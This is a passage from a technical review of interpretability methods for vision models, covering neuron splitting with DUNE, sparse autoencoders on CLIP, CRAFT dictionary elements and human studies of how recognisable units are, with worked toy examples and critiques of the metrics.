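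The next layer receives only the sum of the subunits, which is 6 for both the dog and the maze. If it treats the images differently, it does so because of other neurons. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raises the related concern that methods which analyse a layer's activations in isolation are likely to find patterns in those activations rather than the features that the model's computation uses. DUNE avoids part of this problem because it uses the weights that lead into a neuron. But it does not use the weights that lead out, so its subunits show where an activation came from but not how later layers use it. This is an inference from the design of the method, not a finding of either source.

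The random split and the steering test partly address the objection. The random subunits were as exact as DUNE's but hardly more coherent than the original neurons, so DUNE's grouping captures something about the images. Switching off the chosen subunits also removed objects from captions more selectively than changing whole neurons did, so these subunits affect the output even though the next layer receives only their sum. Neither test shows that the unedited network uses each subunit as a separate feature.

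Exact subunits give the pneumonia reviewer a complete account of the neuron's activation on a patient's film, whereas an SAE that reproduced 90% of the variation would leave some of it out. For the film with both a shadow and lettering, two well-separated subunits would show about 4 and 3, whereas PURE labelled the whole 7 "shadow". The reviewer still needs separate evidence that the subunits are named correctly.

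### Layers, duplicates and weak responses

Bağcı and colleagues apply DUNE only to linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, which combine the channels at a single image position. This excludes the 3×3 convolutions in the middle of each ResNet-50 block. They leave attention and other components for future work. Preparing the DINOv2-B/14 layer took 26 to 30 hours on one GPU, but the finished network ran only about 17% slower than the original.

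DUNE splits each neuron independently, so subunits of many neurons can respond to the same concept. A reviewer who found a subunit that responded to lettering would have to search the layer's other subunits, about 6,100 in all, for more like it before she could tell how much the network relied on lettering. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing duplicates by checking which subunits respond alike. Deleting duplicates from the network would change its output, however, so this check could safely shorten only the list of subunits that a person has to read.

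Another difficulty is that the subunits are rarely inactive. Most of the SAEs in the comparison had a target of about 20 active features per token. DUNE's subunits keep a share of many weights, so nearly all of them produce some output for every token, as the maze subunit does for the dog. Some of these outputs are negative. For example, an image of only a sofa would bring the dog subunit from the earlier example to −2, which is hard to interpret as a fact about dogs. Evaluation with the C-Score and the judges covers only the strongest activations, so it would not reveal this.

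These weak responses affected the results when Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to a small language model, Gemma 3 270M. A judge had to pick out the one passage among five that did not activate a given unit. For DUNE, it succeeded 20.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When a passage counted as active only above 75% of the unit's maximum, the figure rose to 38.3%, still below the BatchTopK SAE's 42.6%. The subunits had recognisable themes at high activations, but one could infer almost nothing about the text from knowing only that a subunit was active.

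## Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

PURE, the rewiring of channel 1660 and DUNE all start from a single neuron and divide up its inputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead splits all the neurons in a layer at once, because each feature it learns can draw on any of them. Researchers have used SAEs mostly on language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP's image network, scored the resulting features and compared the scores with people's judgements.

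### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

An SAE has two sets of weights. The encoder turns the layer's activations, a list *v* of *d* numbers, into a list *z* with one activation per feature. The decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *v*, written *v̂*:

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*v* − *b*))

*v̂* = *Dz* + *b*

*E* and *D* are the encoder and decoder weight matrices, and *b* is a learned vector of constants. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction in activation space. The number of features is *d* times the expansion factor. CLIP's last layer has *d* = 768 outputs, so an expansion factor of 4 gives 3,072 features.

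In the simplest version, training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖*v* − *v̂*‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes most features to zero. Training requires no labels or predefined list of concepts.

Suppose an SAE with three features is trained on the toy layer that stores cat, car and clock in two neurons. It has learned the three directions and uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, with *b* at zero. The encoder then reads the features back as before. For a cat alone, it outputs 1 for cat and 0 for the others, and the decoder returns the original (1, 0). For a cat and a car together, with activations of (0.5, 0.87), the encoder correctly identifies both concepts and outputs 0.5 for each, but the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), which is half the original activation.

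The penalty can also favour the wrong features. Reconstructing that picture exactly would require the cat and car features to activate at 1 each, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single "cat with car" feature pointing towards (0.5, 0.87) would reduce the penalty to λ. If cats and cars usually appeared together, training would therefore favour the combined feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. If a clinic's lettering appeared only on films with a hazy shadow, an SAE might well learn one feature for both.

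### Variants used on vision models

A TopK SAE keeps the *K* largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so developers can choose the number of active features directly, without a sparsity penalty. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), a study of a model trained on neural recordings, gives the formula as *z* = TopK(*E*(*v* − *b*)). Pach and colleagues used BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of images, so a crowded photograph can use more features than a plain one.

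Matryoshka SAEs arrange their features in nested groups. Pach and colleagues used four groups, containing the first 6.25%, 18.75%, 43.75% and 100% of the features. Each group has to reconstruct the activations using only its own features, which should make the early features broad and the later ones specific. On photographs of plants and animals, the images that most activated later features tended to come from more closely related species, but the trend was weak and the second group did not follow it.

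In a standard SAE, a feature's decoder direction can point anywhere, even where no image's activations lie. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. To keep the computation manageable, it first uses k-means to reduce the data to 32,000 cluster averages. A relaxed version lets the directions deviate slightly from the weighted averages, which improves the reconstruction.

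### The Monosemanticity Score

Pach and colleagues score a unit by how similar the images that activate it are. They rescale its activations so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and use DINOv2 to measure the similarity of every pair of images:

Monosemanticity Score = sum of (*w*ᵢ × *w*ⱼ × similarity of *i* and *j*) / sum of (*w*ᵢ × *w*ⱼ)

Here *w* is the rescaled activation. DUNE's C-Score has the same form but uses only a unit's top 100 images, whereas this score uses every image in the dataset.

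Suppose the dataset consists of two parrots, a ruler and a phone. The similarity is 0.8 between the parrots, 0.2 between the ruler and the phone, and 0 for every other pair. Three invented units would score as follows:

| Unit | Parrot 1 | Parrot 2 | Ruler | Phone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parrot feature | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Mixed neuron | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Parrot neuron with weak responses | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |

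For the mixed neuron, three pairs have nonzero weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Only the last pair, ruler and phone, has a similarity above zero (0.2), so the score is 0.4 × 0.2 / 1.7, or about 0.05. The third unit responds most strongly to parrots, but its weaker response to the ruler halves its score.

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs, with a target of 20 active features per image. The table gives results for the last layer, with averages and R² from the preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*:

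| Units | Expansion factor | Best score | Average score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP neurons | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 1 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 70.1% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 4 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 77.1% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 64 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 79.1% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 1 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 4 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 74.1% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 64 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 78.2% |

The features scored higher even at an expansion factor of 1, where the SAE has as many features as the layer has neurons. At that size, about 90% of the Matryoshka features scored higher than the neurons, so the gain does not come only from having more units. Reducing the number of active features per image from 50 to 1 also raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.37, but it lowered R² from 74.9% to 31.3%.

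A feature can score 1.00 only if DINOv2 cannot tell apart the images that activate it, so features with that score probably fire for only a few near-identical photographs. The average scores are a better guide than the best ones, but they vary with depth. In layer 11, about halfway through the network, the features averaged only 0.03 to 0.06.

The CLIP neurons scored 0.0135 on average, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, so the score hardly distinguishes one neuron from another. The scores are probably this low and uniform because neurons are active to some degree on nearly every image. If a neuron's activations on 50,000 images follow a bell curve, an average image gets a weight of about 0.5. The pairs among its top 100 images then account for only about 0.001% of the total weight. Even if all 100 showed parrots, the neuron would score close to the average similarity of two random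 images.

An SAE feature is at zero for most images, so its score reflects the images that activate it. This is an advantage because a person can learn more about an image from knowing that the feature is active. But the neurons' strongest images may be less mixed than the score of 0.01 suggests. On the C-Score, which leaves out images with weaker activations, the gap in DUNE's comparison was much smaller, and one SAE scored below DINOv2's neurons.

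The scores also depend on which network measures similarity. When Pach and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model instead of DINOv2, the original neurons averaged 0.48 and the last-layer features 0.54 to 0.62. The features still scored higher, but scores from different similarity networks are not comparable.

### The score compared with people's choices

To check the score, Pach and colleagues recruited 71 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each of 1,000 questions, three people compared the top 16 images of one unit with those of another and chose the set whose images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. The majority choice counted as the answer.

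The majority chose the unit with the higher score in 82.8% of cases. This rate was 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

The overall figure depends on the mix of questions, which the researchers balanced to cover small and large score differences about equally. Two randomly chosen features would usually have closer scores than the pairs in the questions. In the last layer, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19, so most random pairs probably differ by less than 0.3. For differences that small, agreement ranged from 56% to 71%. The score can therefore separate very coherent features from incoherent ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two features with similar scores people would find clearer.

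### Steering LLaVA

LLaVA passes CLIP's activations to a language model. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE between CLIP and the language model, set one feature to a chosen value in every image patch, and passed the decoder's output to the language model. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a feature that responded most strongly to images of pencils, the poem's subject shifted from love to pencils.

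The researchers also lowered features to negative values to remove objects from the model's descriptions. For a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, the model first called the knives wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but it still described the strawberries.

For a larger test, they used 100 features and compared them with difference-in-means, a common way to find a steering direction. It subtracts the average activations for images without a concept from the average for images with it. GPT-4.1-mini judged the outputs:

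| Result | SAE features | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|
| Concept inserted | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Original request still followed | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Concept removed | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content kept | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The SAE features were no better at inserting or removing a concept, but they disturbed the rest of the output less. Even so, fewer than half of the insertions and about half of the removals succeeded at both changing the concept and preserving the rest of the output.

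A feature's effect can also be broader than the name suggested by its top images. Pach and colleagues found that a feature for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention dogs of any kind. They suggest that the language model may not distinguish concepts as finely as the SAE does. Some other features that detected a concept had no clear effect on the output. A reviewer therefore can't infer from a feature's top images what changing it will do.

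### Reconstruction error

With 20 active features, the CLIP SAEs reproduced between 63.9% and 79.1% of the variation in the activations, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. Making the SAEs wider helped only up to a point. The widest ones on the last layer had 49,152 features and still did not reproduce more than a fifth of the variation.

R² does not measure whether what the reconstruction leaves out affects the network's output. Some of it could be noise that later layers don't use, in which case replacing the original layer with the reconstruction would hardly change the output. In DUNE's comparison, however, the SAEs with coherent features lowered DINOv2's accuracy.

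Average figures are also least informative about rare cues. If lettering appeared on one film in a thousand, omitting it would add little to the average error, so training would do little to make the SAE learn a feature for it. The reviewer of the pneumonia network could then find no lettering feature and wrongly conclude that the network ignores lettering.

### Different features from different runs

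The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed this for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights, and matched the features of each pair of SAEs as closely as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

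By this definition, two SAEs with about 32,000 features on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run. SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and wider SAEs were less stable than narrower ones.

Some of the features not shared between runs were still interpretable. One run had a feature for articles and similar words in legal text, and its explanation predicted its activity well. The closest match in another run responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

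Fel and colleagues found the same problem in vision models. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between the matched features of different runs. On DINOv2, a TopK SAE reproduced 90% of the variation in the model's activations but scored 0.54 for stability. Semi-NMF scored 0.93 but reproduced 67% of the variation. The relaxed Archetypal SAE did well on both measures, scoring 0.93 for stability and reproducing 89% of the variation.

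Part of this gain may come from how it was measured. Directions in the relaxed Archetypal SAE resemble one another more than those in the TopK SAE, so it is easier to find a close match in a second run. In the published pseudocode, the weights that define the directions also start from a fixed pattern, so a new random seed changes less. In Bağcı and colleagues' repeated runs on DINOv2, the Archetypal SAE's advantage over the TopK SAE was only about 6 percentage points.

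A method that returns the same features every time could still return the wrong ones, so Fel and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known concepts. They made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, passed them through a vision model, and gave the SAE exactly as many features as there were objects. They then measured how accurately the best feature for each object indicated whether it was present. On DINOv2, the TopK SAE was right 81% of the time and the relaxed Archetypal SAE 94%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20, so the TopK result is weak and the Archetypal one is a clear improvement. With real photographs, however, the number of concepts to look for is unknown.

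In a second test, Fel and colleagues compared the features with the directions that a classifier's last layer uses for its classes. The closest features in the largest TopK SAE on ResNet-50 had an average alignment of 0.31, where 1 would be perfect. The relaxed Archetypal SAE reached 0.62. These tests support their reply better than stability alone does, because they compare the features with something outside the SAE.

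### Random networks and random features

Interpretable features may not reveal anything about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. The resulting features received automatic interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models.

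A possible explanation is that random weights still turn similar inputs into similar activations, so an SAE can find groups that already exist in the data. The same could happen with images, because even an untrained vision network responds differently to blue skies and green lawns. Pach and colleagues did not compare CLIP with a randomly initialised copy. That comparison would show how much of the Monosemanticity Score comes from the photographs themselves.

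LLaVA's language model was trained to use the activations of an already trained CLIP. In the steering experiments, changing one feature in those activations altered LLaVA's output in a way that matched the images that activate that feature. This shows that some features correspond to information the language model can use, but not that CLIP itself computes with them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied a similar control to the SAE instead of the network, freezing parts of the SAE at random values and training only the rest. In a test of how well a few features predict a known property, these SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones. An SAE has thousands of features to choose from, and a few may track almost any property by chance, so success in such a test is weak evidence that training found the right directions. This result also comes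 from language models, but researchers could run the same control on CLIP SAEs.

Annotated images allow a stricter check. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match SAE features from vision models to human-labelled concepts. They then use pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute to test whether the matched features change in the expected direction and the others stay the same. A reviewer could run a similar test with two copies of an X-ray film, one with the lettering erased. A lettering feature should respond only to the copy with lettering, and a shadow feature should respond equally to both.

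Klotz and colleagues also found that matching a concept to a group of features consistently worked better than matching it to a single feature. A concept that people name with one word may therefore be spread over several SAE features, even when the images that most activate each feature look coherent.

### When the question was about one neuron

An SAE produces a new dictionary for the whole layer rather than splitting individual neurons, so no entry belongs to any one neuron. Multiplying each feature's activation by its decoder weight for a given neuron can still partly explain that neuron's activation. For the picture of a cat and a car, neuron 1 in the toy layer has an activation of 0.5, made up of 1 from the cat and −0.5 from the car. The SAE's features contribute only 0.5 for the cat and −0.25 for the car, which leaves half of the neuron's activation unexplained. The R² for the whole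 layer would not show the size of this gap, which does not arise with DUNE's subunits.

The terms in this sum may also change when someone retrains the SAE. They reconstruct the neuron's activation but don't show what caused it. The encoder takes the whole layer as input, so other neurons can activate a lettering feature even on a film where the reviewer's neuron is inactive. PURE's contribution vectors do trace the activation to the inputs that produced it.

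The new dictionary is more useful than DUNE if the reviewer wants to know whether the layer represents lettering anywhere. One feature may gather a signal spread over dozens of neurons, whereas with DUNE she would have to search thousands of subunits. But switching that feature off changes every neuron to which its direction contributes, so if the diagnosis changed, she could not tell whether the neuron she started with was responsible.

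## Experiments on whether people can recognise what a unit responds to

Most scores for units so far use another network, such as CLIP or DINOv2, to measure whether the images that activate a unit belong together. A more direct test is to show people what activates a unit and ask them to predict its response to a new image. Julien Colin and colleagues at Brown University and ELLIS Alicante, a research institute in Spain, ran two large studies of this kind. The first compared neurons with the units obtained by splitting them, and the second compared the SAE features of six networks.

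### Choosing between two images

In the first study, participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit, nine that activate it very little, and two new query images. They had to say which query image strongly activates the unit, so guessing would be right half the time.

Borowski and colleagues introduced the task to test feature visualisation (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 2020). Participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images, and more often when they were photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel extended the task to nine networks and found that neither larger models nor larger training sets made it easier to recognise what a unit responds to (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023).

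These experiments tested the networks' own units. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) added a second condition, using images from units learned by a decomposition method. The revised version (2026) describes three experiments, each comparing 80 neurons with 80 learned units, with ten trials per unit. The 481 recruits were native English speakers found online and paid $2.75 for 10 to 13 minutes. The analysis covers the 392 who passed the practice trials and attention checks and finished in a normal time.

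### One CRAFT element for each neuron

The learned units came from CRAFT, a method that Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) developed to explain a classifier's decisions. It cuts images into crops, records a layer's activations for each crop and looks for a small set of patterns that add up to those activations. These patterns, called dictionary elements, are directions in the layer's activation space, like SAE features.

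CRAFT finds them by non-negative matrix factorisation. If *A* is a table of activations with one row per crop and one column per neuron, the method looks for two smaller tables, *U* and *W*, that minimise

½ × ‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in *U* or *W*

Each column of *W* is one element's direction, and *U* holds the amount of each element in each crop. Suppose a layer has a mixed neuron that responds to dogs and mazes, a fur neuron and a line neuron:

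| Crop | Mixed neuron | Fur neuron | Line neuron | Amount of element 1 | Amount of element 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Maze | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Small dog in a small maze | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The mixed neuron outputs 6 for all three crops. The factorisation finds the elements (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2), which separate the dog from the maze and show that the third crop contains some of each. Because no value can be negative, elements can't cancel each other out. Fel and colleagues write that this encourages sparse solutions, with few elements per crop, and that people are known to find such elements meaningful. The method requires non-negative activations, such as those after a ReLU, so it can't represent inhibition.

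Colin and colleagues applied CRAFT separately to each neuron's 300 most activating images, learned ten elements from them and tested the one that was active most often. A random element might have captured only noise. Choosing the element with the most influence on the network's output would have favoured the elements over the neurons, because the neurons had not been chosen by influence.

They also checked that the chosen elements matter to the network. In ResNet-50, perturbing an element affected the output about as much as perturbing its matching neuron. In VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network from 2014, perturbing the element had slightly more effect.

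### Three experiments

Experiment I used ResNet-50 and the original task. Participants chose correctly in 78.8% of trials with neurons and 83.5% with dictionary elements. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83.0% for neurons on the same network. Colin and colleagues consider the two neuron results close enough to count as a replication, since the studies used different neurons.

Participants could solve some trials without recognising what the strongly activating images had in common. In one example, the contrasting images showed monkeys, and so did one of the new images. A participant could conclude that the unit did not respond to monkeys and pick the other image.

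Experiment II repeated the comparison with contrasting images that matched the subject matter of the strongly activating ones. If a unit's strongest images showed dogs and buses, the researchers looked for dogs and buses among the 400 images that activated it least. If ImageNet's labels gave too few matches, they used broader WordNet categories, for example dogs in general instead of a single breed. This worked for all but one unit, which they dropped from both conditions. Accuracy was 76.2% for neurons and 85.1% for elements.

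Experiment III used the same controlled task on VGG16, with 77.1% for neurons and 81.5% for elements. The table gives all the results with 95% confidence intervals:

| Experiment | Network | Subject matter matched | Neurons | Dictionary elements | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% ± 1.5 | 83.5% ± 1.4 | 4.7 points |
| II | ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% ± 1.6 | 85.1% ± 1.4 | 8.9 points |
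| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% ± 1.6 | 81.5% ± 1.5 | 4.4 points |

Participants did better with elements than with neurons in all three comparisons, and each difference is statistically significant. If we assume that participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, they recognised it in about 52% of trials with neurons and 70% of trials with elements in Experiment II. The gain is moderate, and participants still failed to recognise the pattern in many trials with elements.

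The averages are over participants, so the intervals probably don't reflect the choice of neurons, and a different 80 neurons might have given a somewhat different gain. The experiments also had no third condition with random directions in the layer, which would be a useful control because random directions looked so coherent in Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment.

### Right answers by elimination

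Matching the subject matter nearly doubled the gain for ResNet-50, which suggests that the process of elimination had helped people more with neurons than with elements. Colin and colleagues inspected the trials by hand and think the control only partly worked.

A later study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), measured how well people can do by elimination alone. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues repeated the original task but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which show almost nothing about what it detects. Participants should have fallen to 50%, but they scored 60% for ResNet-50 and 53% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

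The baselines affect comparisons between networks. With the proper images, Zimmermann and colleagues measured 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for the transformer, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the order reverses. But the result depends on how one corrects for the baseline. People could gain at most 40 points above the baseline for ResNet-50 and 47 for the transformer. They gained 57% of the available points for both, which would make the two networks equal.

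### Deeper layers and different networks

In the first study, dictionary elements from deeper layers were easier to recognise. The correlation between an element's depth and participants' accuracy was 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of dictionary elements over neurons grows with depth.

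The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the advantage itself. One correlation can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them is small. With about 80 units in each group, the two correlations do not differ significantly in either network, according to a rough calculation that treats the groups as independent. Depth also explains only 12% to 14% of the variation between elements.

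The choice of units had a clearer effect on the comparison between the two networks. In Colin and colleagues' data, ResNet-50 and VGG16 scored about the same when people judged neurons (76.2% and 77.1%), but ResNet-50 was ahead when they judged elements (85.1% to 81.5%). An earlier automatic measure based on neurons had instead put VGG16 ahead, by 89.3% to 87.4%.

They attribute this to ResNet-50 spreading its patterns over more neurons. They measured this with the Hoyer index, which is 1 for a direction that uses a single neuron and 0 for one that uses all neurons equally. In a layer with four neurons, for example, the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59. The elements averaged 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16.

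Colin and colleagues interpret the lower value as a sign of greater superposition in their revised preprint. But directions can be spread over several neurons and still be at right angles to each other, like the earlier cat and car directions. Colin and colleagues say only that ResNet-50's representations are "potentially more superposed" in the abstract of the published paper. Dey and colleagues (2025) also report in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* that principal components are more interpretable than neurons in AlexNet. Principal components add no extra units, so some of the benefit may come simply from using directions other than individual neurons.

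### Pointing and naming

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that offer no wrong answer to eliminate. The study covers six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks:

- DINOv2
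- DINOv3, its successor, whose training explicitly encourages local features
- CLIP
- SigLIP, which learns from images and text like CLIP

The researchers trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of each network, with ten times as many features as the layer has neurons. For each image in a shared ImageNet set, they selected the SAE features that mattered most to the network's classification. After removing features that fire on most images, they had between 545 and 1,305 features per network, almost 6,000 in all. They did not test neurons for comparison, so the study compares networks and does not measure how much the SAEs helped.

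For each feature, participants saw a synthetic visualisation, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature was active. In the localisability task, they clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. In the nameability task, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, of whom 228 did the localisability task.

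A click's score depends on its percentile *p*, the share of the photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value. If *m* is the percentile of the average heatmap value, the score is

0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is below *m*

0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise

If a feature is active in such a small area that its average value lies at the 80th percentile, a click at the 95th percentile scores 0.875 and one at the 60th scores 0.375. For a more diffuse feature with its average at the 50th percentile, the same clicks score 0.95 and 0.6.

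Random clicking would average 0.5 on the diffuse feature but only 0.35 on the focal one, so the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues describe as chance does not hold for every feature. People can also do better than random without understanding the feature, for instance by always clicking on the main object. Repeating the control with uninformative images would show how much this raises scores.

To measure nameability, the researchers cut a small square around the peak of the heatmap in each of the nine photographs and used CLIP to score how well the participant's description matched these crops. The scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, compared with an average of 0.19 for descriptions paired with crops from a different feature. Using crops instead of full images favours more detailed descriptions. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored the same on the full images, but the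 second scored about 0.03 higher on the crops. A later version of the paper calls this score plausibility and adds a measure of agreement between descriptions.

### Foundation models and supervised models

The table shows each network's median localisability (as a percentage), median nameability and average confidence. The last two columns come from a short companion paper, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026), by Colin, Oliver and Serre. Coarse alignment is how often a network agrees with people about which of three objects, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, is the odd one out.

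| Network | Localisability | Nameability | Confidence | ImageNet accuracy | Coarse alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 | 78.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 | 78.9% | 50.6% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 | 84.0% | 41.9% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 | 83.9% | 43.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 | 78.2% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 | 80.0% | 40.8% |

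All four foundation models scored below both supervised models in both tasks, though CLIP and DINOv3 were less than one point behind ViT-S in localisability. Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a second method, HSIC. CLIP and DINOv3 then moved ahead of ViT-S by about three points and came within two points of ViT-B. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained last.

The nameability result is more robust. The researchers rescored the descriptions with six other image-and-text models, and the two supervised networks came first every time. But the supervised networks may have had an advantage, because they learned from class labels and the study used ImageNet photographs to find, select and explain the features. A foundation model trained on a wider range of images may have many features for things that rarely appear in ImageNet. Colin and colleagues list training data among the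 factors they did not examine.

Differences between the SAEs do not seem to explain the gap. The SAEs reproduced 90% of the variation in SigLIP's activations but only about 72% in the two supervised networks, so people did better with features from the less faithful reconstructions. Stability does not explain the gap either. When the researchers trained a second SAE from a different random start, 84% of DINOv2's features had a reasonably close match, the highest share of the six networks, yet DINOv2 had the lowest localisability. Keeping only the matched features changed no network's score by more than about three points.

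Six networks are too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is largely unrelated to how well a network performs. With six data points, an ordinary correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlations of localisability and nameability with accuracy in classification and segmentation (outlining the objects in an image) ranged from −0.48 to −0.77, which is not significant but is compatible with a substantial trade-off. Correlations were near zero only on a third benchmark, which tests whether a network can tell which image patches belong to the same object.

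The paper also seems to mislabel these figures. It describes them as Spearman correlations, which compare only rankings, but recalculating from the table reproduces them only with Pearson's formula, which uses the values themselves. Pearson's formula gives the reported −0.48 between localisability and accuracy, and 0.84 between localisability and coarse alignment. The rank correlations are about −0.75 and 0.77, so localisability is about as strongly related to accuracy (negatively) as to coarse alignment (positively). Neither rank correlation is significant.

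The best predictor was locality, meaning how concentrated a feature's activation is in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it by applying the Hoyer index to the heatmaps. It correlated with localisability at 0.91 and with nameability at 0.99. The scoring formula doesn't explain this, because random clicks score lower on focal features. But they tested about ten properties on six networks, so even a strong correlation could be partly luck. They see DINOv3 as a sign that training for local features helps, since it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 in localisability with nearly the same accuracy.

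In medicine, a preference for focal features could be misleading. Some diseases make a whole lung look hazier, and a feature that detects this correctly would be active over a large area. People might do poorly when asked to point to it, even though a radiologist could easily name it.

### Recognising a pattern and understanding a decision

Even if every participant recognised a unit that responds to lettering in the pneumonia network, the reviewer would not know whether lettering had changed any patient's diagnosis. In their second study, Colin and colleagues chose features that mattered to the networks' predictions, but they did not ask participants to predict a network's output.

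To evaluate CRAFT, Fel and colleagues showed people images with a network's predictions and an explanation of each, then tested how well they predicted its answers on new images. CRAFT's explanations significantly improved people's performance in two of three scenarios. In one example from the paper, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap showed where in the picture the evidence was, while CRAFT identified the two most influential concepts as dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in photographs of people shovelling.

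Testing one element per neuron also leaves most of the decomposition unexamined. If 240 of a neuron's 300 strongest films showed a hazy shadow and 60 showed lettering, the most frequently active element would probably be the shadow. If participants recognised it easily, the neuron would count as a success for the dictionary, even though nobody had tested the lettering. The experiments show that a typical neuron contains at least one pattern that is easier to recognise than what the whole neuron responds to. To show that the elements explain the neuron, researchers would have to test all ten and measure how much of the neuron's activation they account for together, including on images that activate it weakly.

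The participants were members of the public who looked at photographs of everyday things. Borowski and colleagues found that photographs were more informative than synthetic images for both experts and lay people, but this is weak evidence about X-rays. Lay people might find no pattern in X-rays that a radiologist would immediately group together, or might see a pattern of dark patches with no medical meaning. Only studies with clinicians can show which of these happens.

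Asking people whether they understand a unit does not replace testing whether they do. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at visualisations of neurons and SAE features and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each was interpretable. Such ratings are quick to collect but can mislead. Participants were more confident about DINOv2's features than about any other network's, yet they did worst at locating those features and second worst at naming them.

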